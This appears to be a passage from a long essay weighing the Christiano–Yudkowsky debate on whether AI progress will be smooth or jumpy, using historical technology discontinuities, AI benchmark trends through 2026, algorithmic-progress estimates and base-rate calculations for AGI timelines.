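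Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI safety, made a similar point about danger. She imagined a universe in which a particle collider could create a black hole that swallows the Earth. That universe's economic history could look much like ours, and the collider's small share of world output would be no reassurance. Christiano replied that he was predicting how the performance of AI systems would grow, not claiming that AI is safe or that the danger will build up gradually. So even if the counts show that a technology will probably improve in steps, they don't show what any of those steps will do to the world.

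The disagreement behind these analogies is fairly narrow. Bensinger was puzzled that anyone could put the probability of a world like Yudkowsky's as low as 5% just because AI research is a reasonably efficient market. He would not have been puzzled by someone who put it at 25% and still thought Yudkowsky far too confident. Christiano gave Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario a probability of 10–20%. He noted that several other strange futures, such as one in which AI never causes explosive growth, deserved similar probabilities, so he could not easily give each of them much more.

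### The first flight and the price of travel

Yudkowsky denied that the Wright brothers' flight was the climax of a long story about travel. Their Flyer was made of ordinary materials, and he complained that his opponents were in effect asking him to explain how it could have been made from a completely new one, as though only that would allow it to break with the past.

Cotra replied that the flight had little effect on the cost of travel for years. Christiano thought this also explained why the brothers had so little competition. An aeroplane had to become much better before it was worth much, so few people put money into building the first one. Bensinger restated the idea as a treasure hunt in which everyone knows where the treasure is and that it won't make them rich. On the rival account, the Wrights had found a real secret. Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano could allow for a secret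 too, but only in a tiny industry where the invention had almost no immediate value.

Both accounts fit the history. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes how the Wright brothers made several advances in quick succession. They tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, built a light enough engine, and worked out how to steer. They could get ahead because so little of the world's research effort was going into flight. Gliders were also almost the only halfway stage between being unable to fly and being able to.

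Nate Soares, another colleague of Yudkowsky's, took Christiano's view to be that AI had its equivalent of the first flight in 2012, with AlexNet, and that the field had since been doing the kind of slow work that turned aeroplanes into an industry. Yudkowsky thinks that large insights are still missing, and that progress could be quick once someone finds them.

Bensinger agreed that the first AGI would be worse than later ones, but he saw no reason it had to be unimpressive compared with the ordinary AI that came before it, as Cotra's argument required. A prototype does not have to be weak, he argued, and the first system able to do competitive research in physics or chemistry would have whatever effects such research has.

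AI Impacts considered this possibility under the name "starting high". Any new invention takes some measures from zero to a positive number, and that number can be large. The first aeroplane was about forty feet wide, so the width of aeroplanes went from zero to forty feet at once. AGI might also start high on a measure that matters. AI Impacts answered that important measures are rarely new. If an AI's new ability could revolutionise the economy, it would also cause a jump in something people already tracked, such as how well they can turn resources into profit, and such jumps are rare.

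This reply works only if someone has chosen the right older measure. The atomic bomb started high and caused a jump in explosive power per kilogram. But the researchers found no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar, so an observer who tracked only the price of explosives would have missed the most important change in their history.

### What makes jumps more likely

Few people in this dispute think jumps are equally likely in every field. One reader of the conversations suggested a simple model based on how much effort goes into a field and how lumpy its discoveries are. Lumpiness is how much progress depends on a few large finds instead of many small ones.

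The effect of numbers is easy to calculate if the discoveries are independent and not too unequal. Suppose that a field's yearly progress is the sum of n improvements, whose sizes have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) equal to their average. Then:

typical variation in yearly progress ≈ 1 ÷ √n, as a share of the average

With four improvements a year, progress typically varies by about 50% from year to year. With 100 it varies by 10%, and with 10,000 by only 1%. Progress in a field with many improvements therefore looks smooth, even though each improvement is a small surprise.

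The calculation fails if one discovery is worth as much as all the others together. Hiring more researchers may bring that discovery forward, but half the progress will still arrive at once. Kosoy suspected that the impacts of inventions are distributed in roughly this way, with a few very large ones and many minor ones. She also questioned whether crowding makes a field's progress smooth or smooth progress attracts the crowd. If a field offers many small, profitable improvements, it will attract many people, since success is likely and doesn't require genius. If it offers only a few large ones, most people will stay away. Adding researchers to a lumpy field might therefore not make it any smoother.

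This is a serious problem for anyone who uses crowding to predict smooth progress. The AI Impacts data can't settle it, because the researchers did not measure how much effort went into each trend. But technologies can improve steadily even when the discoveries behind them come suddenly. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, most technologies combine many smaller inventions and work fairly well without some of them. If engineers can do something well after a year, they can usually do it slightly less well after nine-tenths of a year. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus was easier to use and did more damage, but it was slower and much less accurate. Muskets and rifles followed, and guns improved fairly steadily, although many of their parts appeared quite suddenly.

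A newly opened physical effect can break this pattern. Nuclear fission releases almost no useful energy until it sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb needs several difficult achievements at once. In the same essay's example, if the wartime American bomb project had had its uranium but not the methods for calculating how the core would implode, it would have had only some mostly useless metal. More effort does not make progress across such a threshold gradual, because there is little to gain just below it.

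The remaining variable is a sudden rise in spending. Christiano's view allows that a project larger than all earlier efforts can pull far ahead. This will look like a jump to an outsider who watches only the results, but someone who also watches the budget will see that the large gain came from a large amount of work. Secrecy adds to the effect. Christiano gave the example of a company that puts 20 person-years into a project before announcing it, so that everyone except its staff sees a leap instead of gradual improvement.

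Surges in spending also become harder to repeat as a field grows. Christiano told Yudkowsky that multiplying a budget by 100 is easy when the new total is $1 million and harder when it is $100 million. At $10 billion, he expected it to happen only for the most important tasks.

Lack of interest, the explanation for the Wrights' case, is unlikely to apply to transformative AI for long because transformative AI would be worth so much. Rapid spending could produce jumps for a while. The remaining possibility is a threshold like the one in nuclear fission, which Shah and Bensinger also arrived at. The counts can suggest how rare such thresholds are among past technologies, but deciding whether intelligence has one requires evidence about intelligence.

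### Where a field ends

Kosoy had a more basic objection to the idea of a crowded field, which was that anyone can make a field look crowded or empty by moving its boundary. Hardly anyone was building aeroplanes in 1903, but plenty of people were working on flight if balloons and airships count. When a small startup beats large companies, a defender of Christiano's view can say that it was the only one working on its particular problem, but they would need a reason to draw the boundary around that problem rather than around software as a whole.

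She feared that defenders of the theory could use the same excuse after a sudden leap in AI. Suppose a small group builds the first transformative AI with a "Technology X" that nobody else was using. Defenders could say that the leap fitted the theory because Technology X was not crowded, even though AI as a whole was. If they can fit the theory to any outcome in this way, it predicts nothing.

Other readers tried to defend the idea, and one suggested averaging returns over all startups, including the failures. If investors as a group earned 100% while the rest of the economy earned 5%, something would be badly wrong with Christiano's model, but 10% would look like an ordinary reward for risk. Kosoy answered that even if investors price startups correctly on average, the ones that succeed may still change an industry abruptly.

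Another pointed out that the model already predicts what Kosoy had described. Progress in a narrow field should be jumpy, and progress in a broad one should be smoother because the jumps in its parts average out. No startup had gone from nothing to a trillion-dollar valuation in under ten years, so even the most successful were small relative to the world economy. Kosoy liked this answer but asked how to take the average. By some measures the atomic bomb project was a modest advance when averaged over all military technology, yet its effects were enormous.

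Christiano's reply avoids the boundary problem by starting from the goal instead of the technique. The field then includes everyone trying to reach the goal, whatever method they use, and nobody can narrow the field afterwards to fit the winner. He said he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology suddenly overtook the best existing way of doing something that people care a lot about, even if the goal was as broad as "make money". Technology X would therefore count against him. He accepted that such upsets happen, but thought they accounted for only a minority of progress.

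He also said that a new technique is usually worse at first than the one it replaces. In a small field, nobody notices the new technique until it takes the lead, but in a large one, people start investing well before then. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples. An observer can then follow the fairly smooth performance curves of both techniques and see roughly when the new one will overtake the old.

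Kosoy agreed with much of this. Her concern was that a new idea could change the slope of progress, which makes a long extrapolation unreliable. She had never claimed that the idea must produce a jump on its first day. Another reader doubted that new ideas change the slope very often, and recalled how the chip designer Jim Keller explained the long exponential improvement in computer chips. Keller said that engineers kept inventing new techniques as each old one reached its limit, and that together these produced one steady trend.

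The disagreement then became mostly about timing. Kosoy thought it unlikely that Technology X would appear within the next year, but would not be very surprised to see it within ten. Christiano thought it fairly likely that AI would look quite different within 20 years, but unlikely within five. These forecasts are compatible, and both suggest that a trend in AI is a decent guide for a few years but a poor one for a few decades.

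The boundary problem could still return in one way, if transformative AI comes from outside the mainstream of the field. Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether his view depended on it coming from the mainstream, and not from a corner where other methods had been more profitable a few months before. Christiano said that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He expected whatever led to transformative AI to have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021, when he estimated that the language-model field was still a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than semiconductors. The boundary is therefore testable, at least in principle, because the "rarely" prior would lose its main support if a neglected corner produced the decisive advance.

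### Farming and industry as precedents

The most obvious comparison for a change to the whole economy is another such change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson making this comparison in 2008, when he expected AI to resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. These revolutions are much closer in scale to transformative AI than bridges are, but there are only two of them.

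Whether a transformative change looks sudden depends on the time scale. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, world output over the past 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, as the Royal Navy's ship sizes did. The Industrial Revolution is a later part of that curve, but it looks sudden on a graph marked in millennia. The essay uses "discontinuous" only for a switch to a new pattern of growth, and calls a steep stretch of the old pattern "continuous, but fast".

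Christiano's forecast about doubling times makes this distinction measurable. On the simplest hyperbola, output is proportional to 1 ÷ r, where r is the number of years left until the curve becomes infinite. Output doubles when r falls by half:

time for the next doubling = r ÷ 2

With eight years left, the next three doublings take four years, two years and one year. Growth this fast would still satisfy Christiano's forecast, because output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. An economy that goes straight from doubling every 25 years to doubling in a single year would contradict it. The same test can be applied to periods of any length to look for precedents, by asking whether output ever doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long.

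Christiano at first thought that a fast takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling in one year without an earlier four-year doubling, would be more abrupt than anything in history. A reader then pointed out that AI Impacts had found two comparably abrupt cases in one series of estimates of world output, both from roughly the time of the Agricultural Revolution. Christiano revised his description, saying that a fast takeoff would probably resemble the Agricultural Revolution sped up 10,000 times. He still suspected that better data would make the early accelerations look gentler, though he added that a fourfold change in pace would not seem very strange even then.

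He had good reason to distrust the data. The series combines population estimates from many different papers, and for the early period it assumes that output per person stayed roughly constant. A doubling of early "output" is therefore little more than a doubling of estimated population. Where the series switches between papers whose population estimates disagree, the switch can look like sudden growth or hide it. Assuming constant output per person also removes any change in how productive the first farmers were, which is one of the most important things to measure when studying the Agricultural Revolution.

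Even taken at face value, the two cases don't provide much of a base rate. They come from about the same period, so they may both belong to one transformation. In that case, one of two transformations, farming and industry, was abrupt. If these two were a random sample of such transformations, which they are not, the usual 95% interval for the share that are abrupt would run from about 1% to 99%.

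The precedents rule out one strong version of the "rarely" prior, the confident claim that the whole economy has never shifted pace this abruptly. But they give little support to the "often" prior, because the best candidate took place over thousands of years, in a world with no industry of inventors competing to bring it about. For a forecast about AI, the larger set of ordinary technologies offers better data, but those technologies are a less close match than the two great transformations, which provide almost no data.

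## What AI progress since 2021 shows

Two economic transformations are too few to settle the disagreement, but almost five years of new data on AI have accumulated since Christiano and Yudkowsky's debate. In their chat messages, each named events that would count against his own view or in favour of the other's. They did not agree on rules for judging these events, so this is a looser test than a bet.

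### What each man said would count

Christiano's clearest test of his view involved machine translation, which large companies had worked on for years. He would be surprised if anyone matched the best existing quality with a tenth of the compute, the calculation used to train a model. If DeepMind beat Google Brain by that much within a year, he would call it "a significant strike" against his view. The two systems had to date from the same time. Yudkowsky remarked that papers claim tenfold savings all the time, though usually over the best system of two years earlier.

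Christiano also said he would be surprised if a single clever idea helped more than quadrupling the compute, though he considered a twofold saving normal. He expected that within a few years even a fourfold gain would surprise him very much. It would be far outside his expectations if teams of 10 or 20 people achieved hundredfold savings as transformative AI drew near, or if AI could fully replace programmers while little money was going into improving it.

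Yudkowsky expected more wins on the scale of the transformer. He separately predicted that AGI would take at least one more big insight, and maybe two to four, because just enlarging existing networks would not be enough. His example of a big insight was learning how to train networks with many layers, and he did not count the transformer as one.

He also named events that would fit Christiano's view better than his own. Investment of more than $50 billion in one model would shift him slightly toward Christiano's view, and $10 trillion would shift him a lot. His own view allowed for such spending, but Christiano's predicted it more specifically.

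| Marker from 2021 | Whom it would favour | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A small team matches the best system on an established task with a tenth of the compute | Yudkowsky | No clear case, but little data |
| Single ideas worth more than a fourfold rise in compute keep arriving | Yudkowsky | One probable case |
| The leading systems come from large, crowded efforts | Christiano | True so far |
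| AI can replace programmers while investment in AI is small | Yudkowsky | Investment is no longer small |
| AGI needs at least one more big insight | Yudkowsky | Cannot be judged |
| More than $50 billion goes into one model | Christiano, slightly | Unclear |
| A computer proves the Riemann hypothesis before AI speeds up world growth | Yudkowsky, slightly | Neither has happened |

### A steady index with one break

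The best evidence for smooth progress comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen almost linearly, by 14 points a year. Of the 13 models that set a new record in that period, up to June 2026, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and none from a small outsider. The largest increase between records was six points, when OpenAI's o1 appeared in December 2024. No later record added more than 3.2 points, less than three months of progress at the current rate.

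The line also passed a small test. Extending it from the records up to June gave a predicted score of 165.3 for 3 September 2026, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch scored it at 167.

But the line begins where the trend changed, with the first reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Before that, the best score was rising by only about six points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, tested it on later data, then added another observation and repeated the test. On three of the four measures, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to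 three times as steep.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, had no break. Models get five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on those conditions. The data also include only about a year of models from before the change, so a break would be hard to detect. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can reward models for correct ones. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the index suggests.

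When o1 appeared, it stood about 8.4 points above the line for non-reasoning models, equal to 16 months of progress at the old rate. That is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But a forecast based on the old line would have been badly wrong by June 2026, 21 months after the break. The line gives about 144 for that date, while the actual record was 162.5, a gap of almost three years of progress at the old rate.

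This is one of the occasional upward breaks that Yudkowsky expected. Cotra suggested a bet on how many measures in a basket would break upwards within two or three years. Epoch's result is the kind of event she had in mind, though it would not have settled her bet, which was about the performance of a model of a given size. Christiano can point out that the line was steady before the break and has been since.

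Growing inputs account for much of the steadiness. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use in the study described below. At that rate, it grows about a thousandfold in five years. Epoch AI considers exponentially growing investment central to AI progress. This growth fits Christiano's view but provides little evidence for it over Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky also expected companies to buy more compute as they got more from it.

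### Why single tests leap while the index does not

Progress looks very different on individual tests. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, in which a system must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The best AI score was 0.50% at the launch in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in late July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% six weeks later. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored only six points higher than Sol on the Intelligence Index, another average over many tests.

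A standard formula explains how both can happen. Epoch AI used it to build the mathematics index in its April study:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. In an invented example, every question on a test has *b* = 160, on a scale like Epoch's, and *a* = 0.5.

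| Ability of the best model | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| 150 | 0.7% |
| 155 | 8% |
| 160 | 50% |
| 165 | 92% |
| 170 | 99.3% |

Ability rises by five points in every row, but the score rises by 7, 42, 42 and 7 percentage points. If ability rises by 14 points a year, the score climbs from 8% to 92% in less than nine months. If we add similar tests with difficulties of 140, 150, 170, 180 and so on, scores on one or two of them are climbing steeply at any moment, while the rest are near 0% or 100%. Each test still shows a real leap, but the leaps happen at different times, so the total across all the tests rises almost evenly.

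ARC-AGI-3 fits this pattern surprisingly well. In the formula, steady progress appears as a steady rise in the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100%. The log-odds of the best score were about −5.3 in March, −0.8 in late July and 0.5 in early September. They rose by about 1.1 a month and then 1.0 a month, so the most dramatic leap of 2026 lies close to a straight line. However, three points are weak evidence, and the score also depends on how efficiently a system plays. The complaint about the double exponential for telecommunications also applies here, because nobody would have drawn this line in March.

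The designers of a test can almost guarantee a steep rise in AI scores by choosing tasks that AI does badly on. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the tasks in this series are hard for AI and easy for people. Two people who tried the private tasks of the first version scored 97% and 98%, and every task in the second was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. AI scores on such a test start low, and if AI keeps improving, the steep part of the curve comes next. Someone who counts leaps on such tests will find many, which is the selection problem that AI Impacts faced.

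Developers also aim at the tests themselves. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a tight loop in which the measures that researchers use to assess AI are also the targets they optimise. In medicine, ethical and practical limits prevent doctors from repeatedly adjusting treatments to raise a score. A new AI test is still an uncrowded target for its first few months, because nobody can work on it before it exists, so this loop need not conflict with Christiano's claim about crowded fields. Christiano made a similar argument in November 2021 about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play.

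Some of the rise can come from the test's set-up. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model can carry over from one step to the next. The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 keeps only the notes the model saves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a second harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. With the second harness, Astra scored 99.9% and the run cost $18,817, compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in this harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. Many reports, including TNW's own first story, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

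In July, OpenAI had tripled Sol's score by changing only how the harness handled the model's reasoning and long conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With the new settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. This is better evidence that the official harness had kept Sol from using an ability it already had than that a small idea produced a huge gain.

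### One large idea and many small ones

Christiano's fourfold limit is about why AI improves. The most direct evidence on this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to divide past progress into the separate ideas that produced it. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that a developer in 2023 needed only 1/22,000 of the compute to reach the same performance.

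The researchers first trained a small transformer, then replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. These components included the rule for adjusting weights and the way the network records word order. Each time, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements increased it by less than a factor of two. The gains from the modern components also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Even with generous estimates for ideas they did not test, the total improvement at this small scale was less than 100-fold.

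Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. For both, the avoidable part of the error fell as a power of compute:

avoidable error = A × compute^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. A larger exponent means that accuracy improves faster as compute increases, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. On these figures, the advantage almost doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating the curves to the amounts of compute used for training in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

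At 2023 budgets, switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better division of compute between larger models and more training data, gave another 3.7-fold gain, and all the other changes together gave 2.6-fold. These multiply to about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88%.

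These numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest networks in the experiments had 29 million parameters, or adjustable weights, and a typical 2023 compute budget was on the order of 100,000 times larger than what the experiments used. If the gap between the exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held in place at the small end. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs' results. But in every variant the researchers tried, the same two changes produced most of the progress. Their total is lower than the earlier estimate of 22,000, but one critic thinks that estimate is about ten times too high, which would remove the difference.

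This result favours Yudkowsky on where progress comes from. In 2021, he asked Christiano to consider a big idea that works only slightly better than its rivals when first demonstrated but is four or ten times as efficient a couple of years later. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of the transformer's history resembles this. Yudkowsky also guessed that the older methods would fail completely or stop improving at larger scales. The LSTMs in the experiments did neither, but they fell steadily further behind.

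The same result helps explain why performance looked smooth. An idea from 2017 kept producing gains as budgets grew, without anyone having to discover another. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of ever larger modern transformers grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but the same series has a constant twofold advantage when measured against ordinary transformers. A smooth trend in algorithmic progress can therefore come from one large idea and a rising budget.

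*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts this in a simple model. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is

capability = A × T

so a hundredfold leap in A produces a hundredfold leap in capability. If algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them, an extreme version is

capability = min(A, T) × T

With A and T both at 10, capability is 100. If A leaps to 1,000 while T stays at 10, capability is still 100. If compute then doubles to 20, capability rises to 400. In such a world, a sudden discovery does not cause a sudden jump in capability. The paper also offers a different explanation for the finding. Developers were scaling up, so they may have looked for, and found, ideas that work best at large scale. If so, the pattern reflects where they searched and could change if compute became scarce.

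*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 study by Grace, which found that algorithmic gains in fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over several years. This does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because Grace tracked performance over time, while they examined how much each idea had contributed.

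### Reasoning models and the fourfold limit

On these estimates, Christiano's prediction that gains would shrink after the transformer was correct up to 2023. Chinchilla scaling, the largest later change that Gundlach and colleagues measured, had an estimated gain of 3.7, just below his limit. It corrected a mistake in earlier advice about how to allocate compute rather than introducing a new kind of network.

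Reasoning models are a harder case for him. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the change was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. This is more than twice his limit, three years after he said that even a fourfold gain would soon be very surprising. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an ordinary model called V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, less than four weeks later. R1 scored 6.6 points higher on the index, a separate indication of the size of the change, and equal to about a year of progress at the old rate.

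This was arguably only a partial miss. Reasoning models cost more to run because they generate far more text for each answer, so part of the gain comes from using more compute when the model runs, rather than during training. Epoch AI also warns that developers made several changes within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The same argument came up in 2021, when Yudkowsky called the training of deep networks a big insight and Christiano called it an accumulation of small ones.

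Christiano's limit applied to ideas that took little work compared with what the field had already done. OpenAI was one of the largest developers in the world, and if it put much of its research effort into o1, his view predicts a large gain. OpenAI's lead was also short, as is normal in a crowded field where imitation is fast. R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models and scored above both of them, though still below the full o1.

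The size of the gain is still evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but it is a single case, and he did not say how many such wins to expect by now.

### Markers that remain open

The tenfold saving on an established task may never be cleanly tested. A test requires knowing the training compute of both systems, and Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that nobody would release such figures for expensive models. Translation is also now one of many tasks that a general model does, so there is seldom a separate figure for the compute used to train for it.

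The $50 billion marker has a similar problem, because whether a model has passed it depends on how much of the spending on data centres and earlier research is counted towards that model. Large technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, but these serve many models and millions of customers. The $10 trillion mark is still far away.

One clear test is whether a computer proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before world output grows by a sustained 7% a year. Christiano gave this a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky thought it would fit his view better than Christiano's, but he was not sure it would ever happen. OpenAI says Sol has already solved long-standing problems such as the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns networks of points and lines. This is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because Christiano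 had said that even an early proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not greatly surprise him.

Yudkowsky's claim that AGI needs more big insights can't be tested until someone builds AGI, and even then people may disagree about which insights were big. He also noticed a weakness in his own markers for spending. Spending that met them would count in favour of Christiano's view before the end, but Yudkowsky had not set a date by which the absence of such spending would count in favour of his own.

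## From a frequency to the probability of one event

A forecaster who accepts that one technology in four has had a big jump must still make several choices to estimate how likely a particular technology is to have one in the next ten years. Some of these choices can change the estimate tenfold.

The first choice is what to count as the event. EfficientZero, an Atari-playing program, needed perhaps a quarter as much play as an earlier program to reach the same level. In the discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), Christiano said that he would have given far less than 10% to anyone publishing that particular result. For the share of the field's progress that comes from jumps of that kind, his answer was probably more than 10%. Comparing the first figure with a count of jumps in general would wrongly suggest that Christiano was badly surprised.

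### From a count to a yearly rate

The next choice is the unit of exposure, which is whatever gives the event a chance to happen. It can be a year, a technology's whole history or an amount of research. If the unit is a year, the forecaster needs a hazard rate, the chance per year that the event happens given that it hasn't happened yet. When this rate is constant, the probability of at least one event within a given time is

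P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The formula has an exponential because the probability that the event never happens during a period is the product of the probabilities that it doesn't happen in each short interval.

Take Sempere's sample, in which 24% of technologies had a big jump, and assume that each technology has a 150-year history. The rate that produces 24% over 150 years is

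rate = −ln(1 − 0.24) ÷ 150 ≈ 0.0018, or 0.18% a year

Over the next ten years, the probability for one technology is then

P = 1 − exp(−0.0018 × 10) ≈ 1.8%

Someone who follows all 50 technologies for the same ten years has about a 60% chance of seeing at least one big jump, if the jumps are independent.

The ten-year probability depends heavily on the assumption that the histories last 150 years. It is 5.3% if they last 50 years and 0.5% if they last 500. Keeping the 150 years but replacing the 24% with the stricter estimate of 8% also lowers the probability, to about 0.6%.

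In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere instead averaged the time from the first mention of each technology to its first big jump. The average was 1,055 years, or a rate of about 0.1% a year. But printing and aluminium have very long histories, and his sample has only one big jump before 1850. He therefore left printing out and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The remaining 11 waiting times ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which suggests a rate of about 1% a year.

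That 1% applies only to technologies that jump at some point. It comes from an average of waiting times, which leaves out the 38 technologies without a big jump, though they could have jumped too. If each of them had 150 years in which it could have jumped, the whole sample has 38 × 150 + 969 = 6,669 technology-years, where 969 is the sum of the 11 waiting times. Eleven jumps in that time give a rate of 0.16% a year, close to the figure in the worked example. Sempere instead multiplied the 1% by a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust jump, and got 0.1% a year. Using the uncorrected 1% for an arbitrary technology would give a probability of almost 10% for the next decade, instead of 1% or 2%.

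Sempere also doubted that the rate is constant. There might be a minimum wait between an invention and its first jump, or one rate during the inventor's generation and another afterwards. Eleven waiting times are too few to tell whether either is true.

### One chosen point in a long history

The participant in the 2021 conversations who accepted Sempere's 24% for a field's whole history still thought the chance of a jump around the time AI first reaches roughly human-level intelligence could be 5% or lower. Both can be true, because at the worked example's rate of 0.18% a year, it takes 28 years for the chance of a jump to reach 5%. A forecaster who expects AI to pass the human level within a few years should start from a much smaller number.

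However, human-level intelligence is a level of ability and not a date, and one jump can cross many levels at once, as Shulman noted. The natural unit of exposure is then progress instead of time. Large robust jumps supplied about 14% of progress in AI Impacts' average trend, but only 32% of the trends had one, so within those trends they must have supplied about 44%. If the big jumps in Sempere's sample were equally large, the chance that a jump carries a technology past one particular level would be

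0.24 × 0.44 ≈ 11%

Using the stricter 8% instead of 24% would give 3.5%. Both figures are probably too high because of how AI Impacts chose its trends. So the participant was right that 24% for a whole history is compatible with less than 5% at one point, but the second does not automatically follow from the first.

The participant also had reasons specific to AI for going lower: the field is crowded, it has nothing like the new physics behind nuclear weapons, and the jump under discussion would be as extreme as if the first bomb able to destroy a city had also destroyed the Earth. Together these took the participant far below 5%, leaving aside the chance that the whole way of thinking was mistaken. The participant gave a higher probability to a fast takeoff as Christiano defines it, which is a milder event.

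Sempere adjusted in the opposite direction. He guessed that AI had a 30% chance of ever undergoing a large robust jump, at a rate of 2% a year if it was going to. Over ten years this comes to

0.30 × (1 − exp(−0.02 × 10)) ≈ 5.4%

This is more than five times his figure for an ordinary technology. He said he had not derived it in a principled way and that it might change a lot with more thought. He added that one could argue such rates hold only while humans do the research. Sempere's estimate and the participant's can both be right, because his covers any large jump in AI, while the participant's covers one enormous jump at one stage.

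When discussing EfficientZero, Christiano described what this kind of adjustment should depend on. A large gain is less likely if earlier progress was slow, if many people had already aimed at the same measure, or if the new project is small. If DeepMind had recently made an equal effort to learn Atari games from little play and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of big progress. Without such an effort, the gain would have surprised him much less. The probability changes gradually with these facts and never reaches zero.

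Sometimes the details of a case make the base rate almost irrelevant. Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, points out that a person who sees a car coming can judge whether it will hit them without knowing how often cars hit people. Participants in the 2021 debate disagreed about whether anyone could see AI's path that clearly.

### Events that have never happened

AGI has no past frequency. For events without a precedent, de Neufville recommends comparing them with similar but more routine events, working through the chain of events that could lead to them, and remaining very uncertain. Even experts can miss one of the events in that chain. The designers of the bomb used in the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test assumed that only one of its two forms of lithium would contribute to the explosion. Both did, and the yield was 2.5 times what they expected.

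The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases, which he illustrated with the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He imagined a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success, and treated every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. After *n* trials with *s* successes, the chance that the next one succeeds is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

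It is as if the observer had already seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the real trials began.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies Laplace's rule to AGI that costs no more than human work. It counts each year since 1956, the usual start date for the field of AI, as a failed trial. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures in a row is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The rule therefore gives such AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036.

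This answer depends a lot on when the counting starts. It falls to 7% if the trials began with the Industrial Revolution in 1800, because there are more failures to count, and rises to 43% if they began in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. The rule also gives absurd results at the start of a project. It would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. With monthly trials, the ten-year figure becomes 99%. After a long run of failures, though, the length of a trial hardly matters. Starting from 2020, monthly and yearly trials both give a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

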